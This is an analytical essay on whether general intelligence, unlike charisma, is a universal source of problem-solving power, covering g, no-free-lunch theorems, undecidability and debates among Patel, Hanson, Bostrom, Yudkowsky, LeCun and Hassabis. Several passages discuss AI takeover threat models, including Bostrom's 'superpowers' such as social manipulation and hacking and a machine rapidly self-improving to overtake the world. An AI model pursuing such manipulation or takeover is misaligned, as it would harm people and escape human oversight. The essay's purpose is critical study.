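# Is general intelligence a universal source of problem-solving power in a way that charisma is not?

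## What does it mean to call intelligence universal and charisma not?

Intelligence and charisma both help people get what they want, but charisma works only through other minds. A charismatic engineer may persuade a ministry to pay for a bridge and a crew to work on it through the winter, but the load the bridge can carry depends on its steel and geometry, not on the engineer's charm. Intelligence appears to have no such restriction, since the ability to work out what will happen and what to do about it helps with proofs, bridges and elections. Some writers conclude that intelligence, unlike charisma, strength or wealth, is a universal source of problem-solving power.

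Much of the dispute arose over what a machine far more intelligent than any person could do. If intelligence is universal, such a machine could eventually get whatever people get through money, force or charisma, even if it started with none of these. Some critics answer that this is true only because defenders of the claim define intelligence as success. Others say that ability at one kind of problem carries over to other kinds less than defenders suppose, or that many tasks need things that thinking cannot supply, such as time, materials and permission. Writers on both sides use "intelligence" to mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

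### Senses of "intelligence"

General intelligence here means the ability to find effective ways to achieve goals across many kinds of problems. This definition draws on three more specific ideas.

When psychologists give a large group of people a varied set of mental tests, those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The g factor is the statistical factor that captures this tendency. Why the tendency exists is disputed. Because the g factor describes differences between people, an ability that nearly all adults share about equally, such as speaking a first language, contributes little to it, however important that ability is to what people can do.

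Other writers use "intelligence" to mean the capacities that separate humans from other animals, such as language, planning over years, designing tools, and learning from what strangers wrote down. They are comparing species, so the best and worst scorers on an IQ test both have nearly all of this kind of intelligence, while a mouse has very little.

The most abstract definition of intelligence mentions neither tests nor species. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed in 2012 that intelligence is the efficient pursuit of goals across domains. "Efficient" means that an agent is more intelligent if it uses fewer resources to reach the same goal, so one that gets out of a maze after three attempts is more intelligent than one that needs three thousand. "Across domains" excludes a chess program that can only play chess. The definition applies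 as easily to a machine or a company as to a person, which is why people who write about future AI tend to prefer it.

### Charisma as attribution and as signal

The modern concept of charisma comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished rational, traditional and charismatic authority. Officials who act under law have rational authority, and a hereditary chief has traditional authority. Charismatic authority rests on a quality of an individual's personality that leads other people to consider him extraordinary and treat him accordingly. A prophet whom nobody regards as extraordinary therefore has no charisma in this sense, whatever his gifts. *Charisma disenchanted*, a close reading of Weber and his interpreters, argues that Weber did not think of charisma as the leader's own "magnetism" at all. His text is not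 consistent on this point, and in some passages he attaches charisma to institutions and rituals of investiture as well as to persons.

More recently, leadership researchers have started from what the leader does. John Antonakis and colleagues defined charisma in 2016 as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling", and Bastardoz (2021), in *Signaling Charisma*, develops this definition. In economics, a signal is an observable act that carries information about something hidden. The usual example is a university degree, which employers value because people without the ability or motivation would struggle to get one. On this account, a charismatic speech gives followers information about the leader's ability and intentions, which they cannot observe directly. Bastardoz describes twelve tactics that make up the signal. Some concern framing (metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions),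 some substance (expressing moral conviction, voicing what the group feels, setting ambitious goals), and the rest voice, gesture and eye contact.

Weber's definition and the signalling definition both require an audience, so charisma can stand for the power to influence people through signals of values, confidence and emotion, as those people perceive them. The signalling definition also makes charisma partly a product of intelligence, so the two overlap even without stretching the definition of either. Bastardoz argues that less intelligent speakers find it hard to produce apt metaphors and striking contrasts, and *Charisma is a costly signal* (Akstinaite, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes something close to this as a key assumption of modern theories of charisma. But Bastardoz suspects that the link has weakened, because speakers can now copy someone else's rhetoric from the internet,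 and he thinks that professed intentions are even easier to fake when the audience knows nothing of the speaker's past.

### Range, substitution and sufficiency

The claim that intelligence is universal can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others. The labels for them are this report's own.

- The range claim: more intelligence helps with every kind of problem.
- The substitution claim: enough intelligence can produce the effects of any other trait, charisma included.
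- The sufficiency claim: enough intelligence solves any solvable problem, whatever other resources the agent starts with.

Suppose a doctor is shipwrecked alone on an island and bleeding heavily. A cleverer doctor would be better at finding water, improvising a dressing and building a signal that ships can see, which is consistent with the range claim. But she needs a transfusion within the hour. Any hospital could give her one, so the problem is solvable, and she knows exactly how to do it, but the island has no donor. The sufficiency claim fails here because her intelligence can't supply the blood she needs.

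In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Trevithick's life shows that inventive talent need not bring wealth, but it does not refute the sufficiency claim. A defender can reply that he was clever about engines but not clever enough about money. Because the claim is about having enough intelligence, a defender can answer almost any human example this way. A serious test of the claim therefore has to look at limits that would bind any agent, however capable.

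Someone can accept the range claim and reject the substitution claim. A shy candidate with excellent judgement will choose better issues and spend campaign money better than a shy candidate without it, and so will win more votes. But that candidate may never come near a rival who can fill a stadium. Someone can also accept the substitution claim and reject the sufficiency claim, if the missing input is one that no trait provides. The range claim doesn't specify how much intelligence helps, so it would be true even if each further increase in intelligence helped less than the last.

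Range alone doesn't distinguish intelligence from everything else either. Money also helps with proofs, bridges and elections, because people can use it to hire mathematicians, engineers and canvassers, and a charismatic person may achieve a similar range by recruiting clever people. Any contrast must lie in how each one helps. Money and charisma help with a proof by getting someone else to work it out, whereas intelligence is supposed to be the ability to work it out.

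### Is the claim true only by definition?

If general intelligence is the capacity to find effective means across many kinds of problem, then it helps with many kinds of problem by definition. The critics are right that this is a tautology and not a discovery. But the definition leaves a good deal open. If we defined athletic ability as the capacity to do well at all sports, people with more of it would do better at sports by definition. It would not follow that marathon training improves the shot put, that one bodily quality explains success at both, or that enough athletic ability makes equipment unnecessary. Those are questions of fact, and each has a counterpart for intelligence.

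Patel's essay of 16 May 2026 shows how easily a definition of intelligence in terms of goals goes wrong. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point. His definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, because it in effect equated intelligence with power, which is not what people have in mind when they talk about artificial superintelligence.

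Weber defined power as the chance that someone in a social relationship will get his way even when others resist him, whatever that chance rests on. Ignoring the basis is a mistake in a definition of intelligence, since a ruler who gets his way because an army obeys him has not shown that he is intelligent. The natural fix is to compare what agents would achieve if they started with the same resources, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's word "efficient" adds roughly this condition.

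The repair is sound but incomplete. Stalin was a shoemaker's son who had to acquire the resources that a fair comparison would take away from him. He did so partly through luck and partly through patience, suspicion, ruthlessness and a gift for placing allies in useful posts. If all these traits count as intelligence, Patel's difficulty returns in a milder form. If none of them does, intelligence is one ingredient of success among several, which leaves open the substitution claim that it can stand in for the others. No definition can settle where an agent's thinking ends and its other advantages begin, but a writer can state where they draw the line and apply it consistently.

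Patel also considers the narrow alternative, on which intelligence is skill at manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He observes that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill, and guesses, without giving figures, that extreme power may correlate with it even more weakly than with height. One reader responded by asking whether Trump would be more effective at achieving his goals with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Anyone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second accepts that intelligence is an important input to power, but not the trait that the contest for power selects for most strongly. That position fits the range claim well but does not support the sufficiency claim. It also does not contradict Patel's own view that power comes mainly from authority and trust.

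Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay, described a brilliant physicist who may be a fool about society and a president who may have little idea what physics could do with his authority. The reader suggested that a machine could have both the physicist's understanding and the president's social intuition. Perhaps it could, but a machine with both abilities would not show that getting better at physics eventually produces social intuition.

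### "Betterness" and the charge of shifting meanings

In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection to the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself more intelligent and so overtake the rest of the world. He asked readers to imagine someone who discovers a grand theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his own health, wealth, charm and work habits. He then uses his improved abilities to improve the theory. After a few rounds he starts a better business, wins an election or builds a better weapon, and before long he rules the world. Hanson pointed out that nobody worries about this story, because nobody expects such a theory to exist. "Betterness" is a word for what people want from things, and there is little reason to think that one mechanism produces all of it.

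Hanson thought that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent person, firm or nation is one with a great many useful mental capacities suited to its tasks. Making it broadly smarter requires improving many of those capacities, and few theories improve many different things at once. The one exception he allowed was removing a handicap. If a drug has dulled a person's mind, for example, stopping the drug improves nearly everything together. Beyond that, he saw no easy way to make something broadly smarter. He did not call it impossible, but he asked for clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists.

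A critic in the discussion that followed called the comparison unfair because making a better cup of tea and making a better car share no mechanism, whereas the various things we call thinking might well share one. This seems to me a fair reply, though a limited one.

Hanson uses the analogy to warn that a general word need not name a general cause, but this leaves open whether intelligence has one. He did not doubt the breadth of human thought. In 2019 he said that the human brain was far more general than any software, and that this was why human brains still earned most of the wages in the economy. He objects to the idea that a single factor raises every ability together, and a person could agree with him on that and still accept the range claim.

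*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from December 2018, makes a more detailed version of the complaint against *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks; a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, much like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve goals. The essay argues that Bostrom's argument needs different conceptions at different steps.

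His case for rapid self-improvement relies on two conceptions of intelligence. A machine that surpasses humans at every cognitive task also surpasses them at designing AI, and this step uses the conception that covers all human tasks. The conclusion that its intelligence would then grow exponentially relies on intelligence being a single quantity, *I*. If *I* improves at a rate proportional to its present level, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, it grows exponentially. This equation doesn't apply if intelligence is a large collection of loosely related skills, because there is then no single quantity to put into it.

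The same essay bears more directly on charisma where it discusses social manipulation, one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom expects of a superintelligent machine. The others are strategising, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and amplifying its own intelligence. The essay estimates that a machine that could do everything humans can do would very probably have all six. A machine with only a high general score, or only great skill at planning, would very probably not have them all, because manipulating people takes much besides planning. These ratings are one writer's judgement, and the essay describes them as vague and subjective.

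A reader replied that whether intelligence is a single quantity is irrelevant, since a machine could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. The reader's example was Tim Ferriss, an author who credits a handful of learning habits for his success with languages, investments and books. Another reader suspected survivorship bias, in which many people try such habits, a few succeed for other reasons, and those few credit their habits. The point about improving several abilities at once weakens the objection to self-improvement, but it gives no grounds for inferring social skill from skill at planning, and Ferriss's career is too little evidence to justify that inference.

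### Humans and mice

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, avoid the ambiguity by explicitly using the broad sense of "intelligence". In the book's online supplement, *Isn't intelligence overrated?* addresses the objection that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars do better in the world than nerds. They do not dispute this, but by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, which includes the differences between nerds and popular people. It covers an orator's power over a crowd as well as an engineer's skill, since both come from the brain, and even a soldier's aim with a rifle.

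This definition answers the objection about nerds, and it suits the concern about a machine that could do everything human brains do. But it also makes charisma a part of intelligence. Saying that intelligence is universal and charisma is not then means that a whole set of abilities has more uses than one ability in the set. The substitution claim about charisma becomes true by definition for any system with the full set of human abilities, but this doesn't help us determine whether a given system has them. A machine might surpass every mathematician and still be unable to hold an audience's attention. Its theorems would be evidence of charisma only if mathematical ability and charisma tend to occur together, which the definition cannot establish.

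The comparison with mice also does little to explain the cases that prompted Patel's essay. Trump and an obscure physicist both have the human endowment, so it cannot explain why one of them commands a government. Some of the explanation lies outside both their heads, in standing, which is the trust and authority that other people grant. Weber's account of charisma supports this. It requires followers to consider a leader extraordinary, so part of what makes him charismatic is in their brains rather than his.

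If intelligence is defined narrowly, as the g factor or skill at abstract reasoning, it excludes charisma, and the contrast between them is meaningful. Researchers can measure both and look for people who have much of one and little of the other. But universality then has to be proved, by showing that the ability measured by reasoning tests also helps with persuasion, war and running a farm, and by how much. According to the 2018 critique, IQ tests may not capture even planning, since they mostly measure mathematical, spatial and verbal memory and reasoning. Defining intelligence as the efficient pursuit of goals falls between the broad and narrow definitions. It covers machines and does not include charisma by name, but it makes some version of the range claim true almost by definition, and it can be applied only by someone who can say which of an agent's advantages are resources.

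Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend the strongest claim. On a companion page, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence is not one quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks. They argue that humans far outdo chimpanzees despite these complications, and that a similar gap could open between machines and humans. This argument requires that the broad set of abilities grow together, or at least that they can be built together, and that the bottlenecks leave room for a large advantage. It does not require the sufficiency claim.

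## Can any one way of thinking solve every problem?

Defenders of the range claim hold that more intelligence helps with every kind of problem. Taken literally, "every" includes problems with no pattern, and mathematicians have proved that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats any other. They have also proved that there are questions no computer program can answer in every case. How much these results damage the claim depends on which problems its defenders have in mind.

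### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) compared search methods over all possible problems of a simple form. Each problem is a finite set of options with hidden values. The searcher checks options one at a time, and a method is any rule for choosing the next option based on the options and values seen so far. Wolpert and Macready proved that all methods have the same average performance if every possible problem counts equally. For example, someone looking for the top of a hill does no better, on average over all possible landscapes, by walking uphill than by walking downhill or picking points at random.

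A small example shows why. Three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and all eight ways of filling them are equally likely. A searcher wants to find a 1, so we leave out the case where every box holds a 0. The table gives the number of boxes she must open under two search orders.

| Contents of boxes 1, 2, 3 | Looks needed, order 1-2-3 | Looks needed, order 3-2-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
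| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take 11/7 looks on average, and so does every other order. Each order takes fewer looks than average on some fillings and more on others.

Now suppose the searcher learns that box 1 is empty. Three fillings remain. If she starts with box 2, she needs 1, 2 or 1 looks, an average of 4/3. Starting with box 1 would waste a look every time and raise the average to 7/3, so this one fact about the boxes has made one method better than another.

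A searcher can't escape the theorem by switching between many methods, because a rule for switching based on what she has seen is itself a method. Extra thinking time doesn't help either. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different options checked, so a searcher who thinks for a long time between checks still does only as well on average as one who guesses.

The theorem assumes that the searcher learns about the problem only by checking options. Wolpert and Macready exclude methods such as branch and bound, which use the known structure of partial solutions to rule out many options at once. An engineer who understands why bridges fall can find a good design without building every possible one. Much of what we ordinarily call intelligence is the use of such knowledge, and the theorem applies only when the searcher has none.

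### The reply that the world has structure

The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible problems, so a general method can do better than others on the ones we meet. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes a sharper version of the theorem that makes this precise. All methods tie over a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling which option has which value in any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. The seven fillings in the table meet this condition, but the three that remain once box 1 is known to be empty do not, because moving a 1 into box 1 produces a filling that the searcher has already ruled out.

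Sets that pass are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings pass for three boxes, and 31 of 65,535 pass for four. They also extend the result to problems that are not equally likely. The tie then requires every reshuffling of a problem to be exactly as likely as the original, and a probability distribution chosen at random has no chance of meeting that condition.

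Nobody chose our world's problems at random from a list of sets, so rarity alone proves little. Igel and Toussaint's more useful argument starts from the fact that in many real problems, small changes have limited effects. Two points a metre apart on a map never differ in height by the full height of Everest, but if you shuffled the heights around the map, some neighbouring points would. A set of problems with such a limit is therefore never closed under permutation, so at least one method does better on it than another.

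Some of the theorem's force also comes from its finite setting. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that *no free lunch* results hold only in a few extreme cases. This limit matters less in practice because digital computers work with finite sets of numbers.

Wolpert, one of the theorem's discoverers, thinks people take too much comfort from the reply. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he agrees that he used the uniform average only as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. But showing that the world is not uniform does not show which method suits it. Similarly, someone who knows that exactly one of three boxes is empty, but not which one, has no reason to start with any particular box.

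Wolpert's best example is about science. Two scientists have the same list of theories and the same data. Each sets some of the data aside and tests how well the theories predict it. One scientist adopts the theory that predicted best, and the other adopts the theory that predicted worst. Across all possible worlds, their average performance on new data is the same. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine any scientist copying the second, and so do I. He argues that preferring the first scientist's method means making an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state in full.

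Wolpert traces the worry back to David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The theorem is therefore a poor objection to the range claim in particular, since anyone who rejected the claim on these grounds would also have to give up on experiments. It does show that the usefulness of thinking depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A mind does well when its assumptions fit those surroundings, and it has to get the assumptions from somewhere, whether evolution, training or experience.

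### Scoring an agent over every environment

If general methods can win only when some problems count for more than others, a definition of universal intelligence has to state how much each problem counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols:

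Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
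- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

The measure includes every computable environment, so it is universal in that sense, but simple environments dominate the total. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Wolpert makes a related complaint about people who use the same mathematics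 to try to refute his theorem. He says they assume that short programs are more probable and then find, unsurprisingly, that some methods do better under that assumption.

Measuring simplicity raises a further difficulty, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose there are only two environments, and on one reference machine their shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long. Agent A collects a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and nothing in the second, while agent B collects 0.5 and 1. A scores 0.9/8, or about 0.113, and B scores 0.5/8 + 1/32, or about 0.094, so A is more intelligent. On another machine the program lengths might be swapped. A would then score about 0.028 and B about 0.141, making B more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

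Changing the reference machine alters every program's length by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters in many uses of this mathematics, but here a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with an unlucky or malicious choice of reference machine, even AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal, behaves very badly. They concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective.

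The measure is also hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the true score in the limit. I think the definition is still useful because it states clearly what a universal scale would need. Someone has to choose the weights, since mathematics does not determine them.

### Questions that no program can answer in every case

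Even a mind perfectly suited to its world would leave some problems unsolved. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore runs for ever if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so no program can be right about every case.

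Greater intelligence would not enable a machine to solve every problem. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) believes that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, cannot. Fox argues that these two limits are the same. As far as we know, every physical process obeys quantum mechanics, a quantum computer could simulate any such process, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. A superintelligent machine might therefore find faster ways to solve problems without being able to solve uncomputable ones. Fox acknowledges that this argument rests on a thesis about physics that nobody can prove mathematically.

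The halting problem limits single methods that must work for all cases. It does not make any particular case unsolvable, and programmers often prove that the program in front of them will stop. Nor does it refute the sufficiency claim, which is less sweeping than it sounds because it covers only solvable problems, and building a general halting checker is not one of them.

In the preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) draws partly on undecidability to argue that the idea of a universal problem solver is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". An unrestricted class of problems includes the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. If we restrict the class until one system can solve all of it, then in Majumdar's view the system succeeds only because of the restriction, and "universal" just means competent in a bounded domain.

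He is right about the unrestricted class, but it does not follow that the idea of general intelligence is empty. Turing also proved that a single machine can run every program that any Turing machine can run. That result covers only computable functions, but it is still one of the most important discoveries of the twentieth century, because nobody could have assumed that one machine would be enough. Similarly, it would be a substantial discovery that one mind could handle every problem people care about, even though that class is also restricted.

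Majumdar's positive proposal is more persuasive. He argues that anyone who calls an agent general should specify the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the agent may use. But some of his formal results are weaker than he suggests. He claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a general agent stop being general, yet his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate his definition permits. If an agent may fail on 5 per cent of tasks, the proof has to move more than 5 per cent of the mix onto a task the agent cannot do, so the result is unsurprising.

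Majumdar also argues that no program could certify which agents are general. He relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out a program that can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Fox had already argued, in response to an earlier paper, that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether we can decide if a machine has some trait. If Majumdar is right about certification, no test for generality could work for every machine, but that wouldn't stop a machine from being general.

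### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues from Turing's work that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to grasp any idea that can be computed. A computer either can run every program, given enough time and memory, or it can't, and Deutsch thinks minds are similar. On his view, people differ in what they have learned, not in intelligence itself. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could think faster than us and remember more, but it could not have an explanation that we could never understand.

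*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a short critique of Deutsch, objects that this confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. An old laptop can in principle run the same programs as a supercomputer, but it is far less capable. People have limited memory, attention and time, and some explanations may be too long or complicated for anyone to follow. Deutsch answers that we could add memory and computing power to human minds. According to the critique, however, a radically enhanced mind would have a different kind of intelligence, so its achievements would not show that ours is universal.

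Even if Deutsch is right about what humans can reach, that does not support the range claim. The range claim is about what *more* intelligence does, and his universality does not come in degrees. If a village schoolteacher and Isaac Newton are equally universal, universality cannot explain why Newton was better at physics.

A similar disagreement became public in December 2025. On the podcast *The Information Bottleneck*, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said that general intelligence does not exist. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as arguing that we seem general to ourselves because we can consider only the problems we can imagine, and there are many we cannot. His main example was chess. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that humans "suck" at the game because they lack the memory to search through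 enough possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, which is the practical lesson of no free lunch. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

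LeCun answered at greater length in a February 2026 paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). He and his colleagues deny that humans are general even in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and add that it would not matter much if it were, because with finite memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

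Humans do fail at most possible problems, but this is weaker evidence against their generality than it sounds. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, like guessing the contents of a very long row of boxes filled at random, and no agent can do better than chance on them, human or not. Chess is a better example because it has structure that machines exploit and people mostly miss, which shows that humans are far from the best possible players. But generality depends on how many things an agent can learn to do, and Magnus Carlsen can lose to a computer at chess and still be able to learn a great many other things.

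Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to no free lunch, which they restate as the claim that an agent spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This differs from Wolpert and Macready's argument, whose theorem holds however much energy an agent has. The energy argument is sound only to the extent that tasks need separate effort. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

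They propose replacing general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They prefer specialised systems, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Still, an agent that could learn to beat people at anything they do would have most of what defenders of the range claim want, so much of the quarrel with Hassabis is about the word "general".

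If "every problem" means every mathematically possible problem, the claim that general intelligence helps with all of them is false, because careful thought does no better on average than guessing across the whole set. If it means the problems that arise in a world with regularities, the no-free-lunch theorems do not refute the claim. The theorems also do not show that intelligence is enough to solve every computable problem, since a problem that a program could solve in principle may need more steps than any machine could ever run.

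None of these results counts against the substitution claim either. Audiences share languages, fears and habits, so what moved one crowd is some guide to what will move the next. An agent could in principle learn those regularities, just as it could learn the regularities that keep a bridge standing. Whether learning about bridges would make it any better at moving crowds depends on how much the two have in common, which experiments would have to determine.

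## Does ability at one kind of problem carry over to others?

A century of research suggests that pupils who are good at Latin are usually good at mathematics too, but that extra Latin lessons would do little to improve anyone's mathematics. People arguing about universality often mistake the fact that abilities occur together for proof that one of them produces the rest.

### Spearman's common factor

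In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman used preparatory school pupils' rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and tested how well the pupils could tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of these six measures. A correlation is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. All fifteen correlations were positive, and even mathematics and telling notes apart correlated at 0.45.

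| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |

To extract a common factor, suppose that each ranking reflects one ability that all the subjects share, plus something peculiar to that subject. A subject's "loading" is its correlation with the shared ability. If nothing else links the subjects, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The loadings of mathematics and music then cancel out of this calculation:

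(loading of classics)² = (0.70 × 0.63) / 0.51 ≈ 0.86

Classics therefore has a loading of about 0.93. Dividing its correlations with the other subjects by 0.93 gives loadings of 0.89 for French, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.68 for music. This calculation does not use the correlations of French with mathematics and with music, so they can serve as a check. The loadings predict 0.67 and 0.60, and Spearman observed 0.67 and 0.57. The four loadings come close to reproducing all six correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between pupils that the common factor accounts for, about 86 per cent in classics and 46 per cent in music.

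Spearman went further and, after correcting for measurement error, announced a law of the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function", an early version of the range claim. Later data fit this law less neatly. The economist Garett Jones writes in *Hive Mind* that the g factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences on a modern IQ test. He adds that an employer hiring only for mathematics or only for prose would want to know more than an overall score.

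Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the most intelligent person there. He also proposed weighing general intelligence against honesty, zeal, force of will and physical constitution when choosing men to command troops or govern provinces, so even he did not think it could replace all these other qualities.

Physical strength has a common factor too. Jones imagines putting a hundred army recruits through ten athletic events. Those who did best overall would usually also be better at other lifting and carrying tasks. Yet nobody infers from this that strength helps with every kind of problem. A common factor shows only that an ability extends across the kinds of task that the tests sample.

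### Rival explanations of the factor

The correlations do not establish what produces them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, contrast a set of thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers agree because they all respond to one real quantity, temperature. An economic index summarises the performance of many companies but does not cause any of them to prosper. The g factor might be a common cause, like temperature, or only a summary, like the index.

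On the traditional view of general intelligence, people differ in one underlying capacity that affects their performance on every test. A century of research has produced no agreement on what that capacity is. Candidates include brain size, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time) and the speed at which the brain processes information.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a rival theory that every test draws on many small mental processes and that any two tests share some of them. Tests then correlate because they overlap, even if the processes are unrelated. Critics object that some very narrow tests, which should draw on few processes, load heavily on g, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust.

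Their own theory, mutualism, borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species can help one another to grow. Each ability *i* has a level *x*ᵢ that changes over time:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ/*K*ᵢ, summed over every other ability *j*

- *a*ᵢ is how fast the ability grows.
- *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on the person's genes and surroundings.
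- *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*.

Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Suppose two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, help each other with a strength of 0.2. Ben has a limit of 10 for each, and both end at 12.5. Ann has the same limit for reasoning but 12 for vocabulary. Her vocabulary reaches 14.6, which raises her reasoning to 12.9. Across many people whose two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels would correlate at about 0.38, although no single capacity produces both.

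Studies that follow people over time give mutualism some support. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and the better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single underlying capacity. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight (*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*). Neither study assigned anyone to learn words, so something else, such as a bookish home, might have contributed to both kinds of growth.

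In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggested further explanations for the common factor in human ability. Yudkowsky had cited this factor as one reason to expect powerful undiscovered insights into how to build a mind. Hanson replied that it could come from assortative mating, in which people choose partners who resemble them in overall success. If good talkers tend to marry good calculators, their children will often inherit both gifts, and the gifts will correlate even if they share no mechanism. Other possible sources are complementary tasks and some chemical resource that the whole brain uses. Hanson saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have a piece of mental architecture that other people lack.

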